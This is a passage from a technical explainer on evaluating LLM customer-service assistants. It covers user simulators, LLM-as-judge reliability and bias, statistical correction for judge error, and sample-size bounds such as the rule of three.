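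To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions that had already been in use. A judge applied five pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the assistant had checked the delivery data and whether its replies were concise. The researchers also built a plain simulator by prompting a recent OpenAI model without Snowglobe's planning. The table shows the average failure rate across the five criteria.

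| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Plain simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ordering of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. The plain simulator ranked the best version last. Snowglobe's failure rate for version 2 was 12 points too high, so a team should not treat such figures as forecasts of what customers will experience.

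The screening did catch problems. The team wanted a new assistant to make fewer unnecessary transfers to human staff, which the first version made in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions raised the rate to between 28.8% and 34.0%, and a fourth lowered it to 16.0%, so the team could drop the three unsuccessful revisions without trying them on customers. Simulation also exposed failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that interprets tool calls.

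In a larger comparison, the team ran over 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The most promising configuration failed a criterion about retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The engineers reduced these failures by improving the prompt before the live trial.

In that trial, the share of customers who resolved their problem without asking for staff rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. In an earlier trial, the new assistant raised the share by 4.9 points and the satisfaction score by 36.7. But it was compared with an older assistant that handled fewer kinds of request, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from simulation. The study also reports no live trials of the rejected revisions, so it is unknown how often the screen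 rejects a good change.

Nubank deliberately stops the simulation where the assistant calls a tool, because a test conversation must not read real customers' records or order a real card, and the company can test the code behind the tools by other means. The simulation therefore can't reveal slow responses, wrong records or unintended changes in the systems behind the tools. For example, if the code that fetches a billing summary writes dates in the wrong format, a test that uses an invented summary with correct dates will miss the fault. Some integration tests with the actual code and fictitious accounts are still necessary.

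### How simulated users differ from people

Nubank's simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. The median was 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and the median number of messages was six rather than three.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop in which a simulated user normally plays the customer. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

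The simulated customers made the assistant's work easier. They were more polite than people and complained less when something went wrong. They also tended to give all the details at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Laban and colleagues showed that models do much worse when they receive facts piece by piece, and a simulator that states everything in its first message never tests that situation.

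Simulators based on more capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave one model a description of how real customers behave. Some features of its messages became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated customers can understate or overstate how often an assistant succeeds with real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers chose the tasks by their results in five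 simulated runs, which is a noisy measure of difficulty.

Replacing only the model that simulated the customer raised the assistant's success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group.

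The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 49% of the simulated failures to the assistant alone, but only 24% of the failures with people. In those, the customer was more often the cause, for example through a misunderstanding. A team that relies on simulation may therefore focus on the assistant's execution errors and overlook how it handles confused customers.

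Participants in both studies were following instructions rather than seeking their own refunds, so the gap between simulated users and real customers may be larger or smaller than these figures. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking of assistants stays the same. For the billing team, an easier first step would be to compare the lengths of simulated and real messages.

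### Coverage and failure counts

After generating inputs by any of these methods, a team may want to report how thorough its tests are. The nine tests in the covering array contain all 54 pairs of values (100% pairwise coverage) and 36 of the 108 triples (33% three-way coverage). Suppose the team then realizes that accounts can be active, closed or in dispute, and that all nine tests used active accounts. Including account status as a feature adds 36 pairs, of which the tests contain 12, so pairwise coverage falls to 66 of 90, or 73%, even though the tests and the assistant are unchanged.

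A coverage figure for text therefore depends on the features someone chose, the values they allowed and the size of the combinations they counted. Wan and Wang make the same point about their grid. If each kind of image damage at each strength counts as one value of a single feature, and likewise for the text, covering all pairs requires all 400 combinations. Treating kind and strength as separate features reduces this to 25. The cluster total in the STELLAR-D study is similarly limited because it omits any type of failure that none of the methods found.

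Test coverage can also be measured against the written requirements. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a way to do this for code that a language model has written from a description. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link each part of its output to parts of the prompt, to estimate how well a test suite exercises each requirement. Tests guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than tests guided by ordinary code coverage. A billing team could likewise check that each rule in its refund policy has at least one test. But the policy doesn't list the ways customers will ask about its rules, so covering every rule would still leave most of the input space untested.

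The number of failures a method finds doesn't show how many customers are affected, because a search deliberately concentrates on inputs where the application is weak. Suppose a search finds 200 failures, all in angry messages in mixed English and Spanish about double payments. If such messages begin 100 of the million monthly conversations and the assistant fails on half, 50 customers are affected. A second method finds only four failures, all in plain questions about late fees. If those make up 5% of conversations and the assistant fails on 2% of them, 1,000 customers are affected.

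Random selection from a list of features doesn't solve this, since it normally picks angry and neutral messages equally often, regardless of how often customers send each. The failure rate on these tests is an average over the tester's list, and it would match the failure rate in use only by coincidence. Generated inputs can show that a failure exists, give developers an example to fix and reveal whether a new version still makes the same mistake. To estimate how many customers will encounter a failure, the team needs to know the operational profile or sample real conversations.

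## Judging outputs that have no single right answer

A team that has generated 10,000 test conversations also needs a way to decide which replies are failures. A tester can easily check a calculator by working out the right sum another way. For many other systems, the right output is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to establish. Testers call this the *oracle problem*, as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The billing assistant can explain a higher bill in hundreds of acceptable ways, so the team can't compare its reply with a stored answer word for word. Reading all 10,000 conversations, at two minutes each, would take one person about eight working weeks.

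### Exact rules and human reviewers

Ordinary code can check some requirements. For example, it can compare every amount in a reply with the account summary, or search the log for a handover whenever the assistant promises that a colleague will call. Such checks cost almost nothing to run, but they only work for requirements that someone can state exactly. A rule that searches for "we will refund" to catch promised refunds misses "you'll have that money back on Friday" and wrongly flags "we will refund late fees only within 30 days".

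Past replies by human staff can be a poor standard for judging an assistant, because staff may have relied on records that the assistant can't see. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 2,760 staff replies from the support logs of a referral programme. They used a language model to split the replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each in the knowledge base and tool records. It verified 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, so many may well have been true.

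Human reviewers can judge a reply however it is worded, but they often disagree. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. Six people had scored how well each message described the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores differed by two points or more on almost half. Reviewers would probably agree more often on whether a reply breaks the 30-day refund rule than on whether it explains a charge clearly enough.

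### Metamorphic relations

*Metamorphic testing* avoids the need for a right answer by comparing the outputs for related inputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable*. The tester writes down a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that if two inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For the billing assistant, x₁ and x₂ could be the same late-fee question worded two ways, and both should get the same decision. In another relation, the fee could be 29 days old in x₁ and 31 days old in x₂, which should change the decision from yes to no. A single relation can serve as the oracle for any number of generated questions.

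In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of them. The three models, including an early GPT-4, violated the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers inspected more than 900 violations and found that 62% were real faults. The most common false alarms occurred because the program had changed the input too much or too little, for example by misspelling "capital" as "apitpul". Others occurred because the software failed to recognise that two replies meant the same thing, so comparing free text is itself a smaller oracle problem.

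Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could also count the wrong answers that the relations failed to detect. In about 27% of tests the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, and in about 10% the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers, probably because the model often made the same mistake twice. For example, a billing assistant that always gives the refund period as 45 days would pass every rewording test, even if that were wrong.

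### Language models as judges

A *judge* is a language model used as an oracle. The team's software sends it the conversation, the account summary, the relevant policy and a question such as "Does the assistant promise a refund that the policy forbids?" The judge returns a pass or a fail, often with a reason. It can handle any wording and costs far less than a human reviewer, but the team has to find out how often it is wrong.

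Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgements in total. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, the best judges agreed with human experts about 85% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

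A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge reached only 0.51, although part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a team can't safely choose a judge by its rank on one general benchmark.

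*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a test closer to the billing assistant, using a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its replies from 0 to 2. For correctness, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44 and the human raters averaged 1.24, with low agreement between them (kappa 0.14). They agreed more on whether the retrieved documents supported the reply (kappa 0.40). Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while the fourth, ChatGPT, raised false alarms more often.

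Low agreement between an LLM judge and human raters can reflect disagreement among the humans themselves. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between a judge and a human expert on one difficult category, and only 0.54 between two human experts. He et al. made a fairer comparison by testing each human rater against the median of the others. The best judges from the three original studies still scored below this human baseline overall, and three newer frontier models were not consistently better.

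Some judging errors follow a pattern, such as favoring replies for their position or length. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of replies in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points off and the small Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Two of the judges with a strong position bias gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased. The preference for longer replies that researchers reported in 2023 had nearly disappeared.

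Judges can also favour their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. On a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The billing team should therefore avoid a judge from the same family as its assistant. It should also keep the judge's instructions fixed between versions, because small changes in wording can alter the verdicts (*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026).

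A judge that detects a problem is of little use if its instructions give it no suitable place to record that problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders. The judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in order confirmation or the shopping cart, and 113 of these led to a low score for brand voice. None blocked a release, because the developers had not connected the automatic release check to the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the release check flagged nothing. The billing team would need to give its judge a separate question about, for example, false reports that a problem is resolved, and use the answer in its release check.

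### Correcting for judge error

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a pass-or-fail judge. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share q of all conversations:

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and the billing assistant fails in 0.2% of its million monthly conversations.

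| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable | 19,960 | 978,040 | 998,000 |
| Total | 21,760 | 978,240 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 2.2% of conversations as failures, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of those flagged are real failures. Acceptable conversations outnumber failures 499 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on them produces many more false flags than correct ones. If 20% of conversations failed, the same judge would flag 19.6%, close to the true rate.

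Solving the equation for p gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here it gives (0.02176 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.002, the true rate. But the team doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so it has to estimate them by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on some conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made this kind of comparison for GPT-5.4, which judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be from 0.91 to 0.99.

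That uncertainty would make the correction useless for the billing assistant. If the team slightly overestimated the specificity, at 0.985, the corrected failure rate would be 0.76%, almost four times the true rate. An estimate of 0.975 would make the corrected rate negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. For failure rates, their variance formula becomes

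Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m_F + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m_A] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of conversations the judge scores, and m_F and m_A are the numbers of failures and acceptable conversations that people have labelled. Suppose the judge scores 100,000 conversations, and people label 200 failures and 2,000 acceptable conversations. If the team somehow knew the judge's exact accuracy, its 95% confidence interval, which expresses the sampling uncertainty, would run from about 0.1% to 0.3%. With the estimated accuracy it runs from 0 to 0.9%, or up to 9,000 failed conversations a month. Nearly all the extra width comes from the uncertain specificity.

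People would have to label about 97,000 acceptable conversations to narrow the interval to 0.1 points either side, however many conversations the judge scores. Without the judge, they would need to label only about 7,700 randomly sampled conversations. Judges compare better with human labelling when failures are common, but Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human labelling on a benchmark of chatbot preferences. GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on an easier benchmark.

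The judge is more useful here as a filter. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 2,200, and reviewers who read them all would find about 180 real failures, or 0.18% of the total. They would also need to read a random sample of the conversations that passed. If a sample of 2,000 contained no failures, the judge could still have missed failures in up to about 0.15% of conversations. Reviewers would therefore need to read about 4,200 conversations to place the true failure rate roughly between 0.18% and 0.33%.

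The labels can also become outdated when the assistant changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. When Fiedler applied one shared correction to both models, one comparison confidently favoured the worse model. A billing team that changes the model behind its assistant should therefore label new conversations before comparing the two versions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge in red-teaming is also only a stand-in for the true criterion, so attack success rates call for the same caution.

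### Errors that judges share

Teams sometimes let several judges vote, hoping their errors will cancel out. This works only if the judges make mistakes on different conversations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. A simulation in which the judges' errors were independent predicted about 94%.

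Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

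Agreement between judges can't reveal an error that they all make, because it is calculated only from their verdicts. If every judge accepts a polite, confident explanation that cites the wrong billing period, their agreement is as high as if the explanation were correct. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive a legal analysis was. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. This is weaker evidence of a shared bias than Kohli's result, because the annotators agreed so little that their average is an unreliable standard.

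To find errors the judges share, the team has to compare their verdicts with information that doesn't come from the judges, such as human labels or the billing records. A human reviewer who reads only the conversation could also accept the wrong billing period, so the reviewer needs to see the customer's bill as well.

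## What a random sample of conversations can establish

Once the billing team can tell whether a conversation contains a failure, which conversations it should test, and how many, depends on what it wants to learn. Zhao separates two purposes. *Debug testing* looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, and deliberately uses more hard or suspicious inputs. *Acceptance testing* checks whether the evidence supports a stated limit on the application's failures in use, so it needs ordinary inputs in their ordinary proportions. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving instructor, who makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to an examiner, who follows a set protocol meant to resemble normal driving.

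Most of the generation methods described earlier, such as covering arrays and guided search, are forms of debug testing. They produce a list of faults, but neither the length of that list nor how quickly it shrinks is a measure of reliability.

### Why counting faults does not measure reliability

The classic evidence against this comes from IBM, where Ed Adams traced several years of reported failures in nine of the company's most widely used software products to their origins. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his data, which group the faults by how often each would trouble a user. The table gives the average over the nine products.

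| One failure per … years of use | Share of faults | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products, with 31% to 34% of each product's faults in the 5,000-year class.

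A team could therefore fix most of the faults in such a product without users noticing any difference. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

Cobb and Mills calculated from these data that tests drawn according to actual use improve the average time between failures 21 times as fast as tests designed to cover the code. The exact factor deserves some caution, because they were promoting a development method built on such tests and their calculation assumes that coverage tests find rare faults as easily as frequent ones. The calculation also counts all failures as equally bad, whereas a billing team might reasonably spend a week on a rare fault that shows one customer another customer's account.

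### The rule of three

The team estimates the failure rate by drawing a random sample of real customer conversations and counting the failures. Each conversation needs only one run, because the randomness of the model's replies is part of what customers experience.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

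(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 95% describes the method rather than the particular assistant. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such samples would contain no failures.

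The table applies the rule to a million conversations a month, with reviewers who take two minutes to read each one.

| Clean conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month still possible | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,000 hours |

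The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs. The result is the same whether customers could send 10^20 different messages or 10^106, because random sampling justifies treating the tested conversations as representative of the untested ones. A tester who had merely seen the assistant answer 200 questions correctly lacked that justification. If those 200 had been a random sample, they would have shown a failure rate below about 1.5%.

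One person would need about six months to read 30,000 conversations, and finding no failures in them would still allow for 100 failures a month. Lowering that limit to one failure a month would require reading three million conversations without finding a failure, which would take the same person about 50 years.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good assistants. An assistant that fails once in 30,000 conversations fails a third as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 37% chance of passing a test of 30,000 conversations. The team can allow some failures if it reads more conversations. The upper bound is about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. Reading 77,500 conversations and accepting up to three failures therefore supports the same limit, and the good assistant would pass about 74% of the time.

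The team has to choose such a plan in advance. If it starts with 30,000 conversations, finds a failure and keeps adding conversations until the bound looks acceptable, a bad assistant has several chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### The limits for very high reliability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

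In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify a very low failure rate by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and the estimate would still be based on only that one failure.

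Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their model, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. An observer who has seen 1,000 clean hours should give even odds that the program will last another 1,000. For the billing assistant, 30,000 clean conversations give even odds of a failure in the next 30,000, which arrive in less than a day. An observer could start from a more favourable opinion, but very strong claims would then rest almost entirely on that opinion. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts.

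Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. The frequent faults show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system tested this way. After 40 failures, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Butler and Finelli projected the trend for one experimental program and found that it would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

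A chat assistant is easier to test than an autopilot in one respect, because the team can run many test conversations at once, far faster than customers would produce them. Butler and Finelli recognised a similar exception. By their formula, engineers would need only 16 days to assess a system that receives one input a month if they could test each input in a tenth of a second. They added that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it, which is the billing team's difficulty.

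Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and wrote that faster, cheaper computers had made very large test runs feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then mattered more than the number of tests.

They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They argued that the claim and the confidence level determine how much failure-free operation is needed, and that an organisation can then judge whether that amount is feasible. By that reasoning, the billing team can easily read enough conversations to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take a great deal of reading, and one in a million is probably out of reach by reading alone. Statistical extrapolation from near-failures can sometimes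 go further, but only with additional assumptions.

### When the sample does not match actual use

These bounds all depend on the sample matching the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) show how much the profile can matter in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define a language model's reliability as the probability that, for a stated mix of tasks, it completes a specified number of future tasks without failure. Their statistical method, HIP-LLM, estimates the success rate on each kind of task and weights it by how often that kind occurs.

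One experiment varied the mix of two reading tests: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of the RACE-H questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table shows the weighted averages of these scores for the three mixes.

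| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

With the first mix the two models look almost equally reliable, and with the last they are 26 points apart. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on RACE-H, so GPT-4o's 55% may partly reflect how the researchers scored its answers. The mixes are also invented. But the mix would affect the overall score in the same way for any application that is much better at some tasks than at others.

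The mix of conversations the billing assistant handles can change within weeks. Suppose it fails in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and in 2% of those about a price increase. In May, 1% of conversations concern a price increase, and the overall failure rate is 0.12%. In June the company raises its prices and that share goes up to 10%. The failure rate becomes 0.29%, or 2,900 failed conversations a month instead of 1,190, although nobody has changed the assistant. A larger sample from May would only have made the estimate for May more precise.

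A sample that leaves out a group of conversations can't show how often the application fails in them. If the reviewers read only English, and 4% of a million monthly conversations are in Spanish, the sample gives no upper bound on the number of failures in those 40,000 conversations. Zhao points out that statistical weighting cannot replace observations from a part of the usage profile that the team never sampled.

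Even a random sample can reveal little about small groups. If 0.1% of conversations come from people closing a dead relative's account, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 such conversations. If none of the 30 fails, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is still about 10%. All 100 monthly failures that the full sample can't rule out could therefore fall on these 1,000 customers.

The team can address this by sampling the group more heavily. It might read 300 such conversations, which would lower the group's bound to 1% if all were clean, and then give the group its true weight of 0.1% in the overall estimate. Zhao notes that the same technique, *importance sampling*, lets one set of tests serve both purposes. The team tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur, then corrects for this, which works only if it knows how much more often it selected each kind of case. A clean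 score on a public benchmark gives no bound for the assistant because nobody drew the benchmark's questions from its customers' conversations with known probabilities.

### When the observations are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the team samples 200 conversations with ten replies each and counts 2,000 trials. If the assistant misreads the bill in its first reply, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next few, so replies within a conversation tend to be right or wrong together. The team can calculate the effective number of trials with the same formula used for votes on a panel of judges, dividing the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per conversation (here, ten) and ρ is the average correlation between replies in the same conversation.

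Suppose a sample has 2,000 replies from 200 conversations of ten replies each, and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.3. The sample then gives about as much information as 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 540 independent replies. If none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per reply would be roughly 0.56%, rather than the 0.15% a team would report if it ignored the correlation.

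A team can't estimate the correlation between failures from a sample that contains none, so it has to use earlier data or a cautious guess. Counting whole conversations avoids this problem within each conversation, which is one reason to define the failure rate per conversation.

Conversations can still depend on one another. Zhao lists shared customers, incidents, retrieved documents and server conditions among the causes. For example, a faulty billing run might lead thousands of customers to ask the assistant the same unusual question on the same day. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups of related conversations are large. If conversations on the same day have a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 30,000 spread over 300 days, at 100 a day, is equivalent to about 15,000 independent conversations. The same number taken from 30 days, at 1,000 a day, is equivalent to about 2,700, and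 its upper bound is about 1 in 900 instead of the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent conversations would give.

The team should sample a few conversations from each of many days and customers, and record which ones share a customer or an incident. It can then use methods that treat each cluster of related conversations as a unit, such as repeatedly resampling whole days to see how much the estimate varies. Zhao cautions that no single method suits every kind of dependence. HIP-LLM, for instance, assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that remembers earlier sessions.

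### When the configuration changes

Any change to the configuration creates a new system to test. If a team finds one failure in 30,000 conversations and rewrites the system prompt to prevent it, they can no longer count the other 29,999 as evidence about the new system. Even a small correction can cause new failures. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he traced at IBM came from attempts to fix other failures.

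Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a fix, an assessor can be confident that the program is even as reliable as before only if there is good reason to think the fix introduced no new fault. The only way they saw to get that confidence was to run the program for a long time again.

A good record with earlier versions gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For an observer with no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five earlier versions of the assistant all met their limit, the probability that the sixth will too is 6/7, or about 86%. The formula assumes that the new version is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other, which is doubtful when the team has just replaced the model.

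### A claim that a sample can support

Zhao gives an example of a claim a team could make about a billing assistant. The team accepts a specific version, for customers with a specific operational profile, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of failures of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5%. Materially wrong billing advice is one such failure, and the unit is one conversation about a billing dispute. The decision holds for a stated period and within stated limits on what may change.

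The rule applies the 2.5% limit to the upper bound, not the observed rate. In Zhao's example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the team doesn't accept the version. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. The sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 2.5%, but it doesn't show that the true rate is that high. If failures continued at the same rate, about 1,450 conversations would bring the upper bound just below the limit. If there were no failures, about 120 would be enough.

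The claim applies to customers as they normally behave, but not to attackers, who choose their inputs in response to the defences and so don't follow any operational profile the team could sample.

Zhao's 2.5% limit is only an illustration. If all of the assistant's million monthly conversations were billing disputes, a version that met this limit could still give seriously wrong service in almost 25,000 of them. A company that finds this unacceptable can set the limit at 0.1%, but it would then need about 3,000 sampled conversations with no seriously wrong service, and a new sample of that size after every change that voids the claim.

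## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

If the billing team reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious failure, the rule of three still allows for as many as 1,000 serious failures a month. The true number could also be one a month, and the team can't tell from the sample which is closer. At the current scale of use, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, failures that developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether it passed, though these require further assumptions.

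### Extrapolating from near-failures

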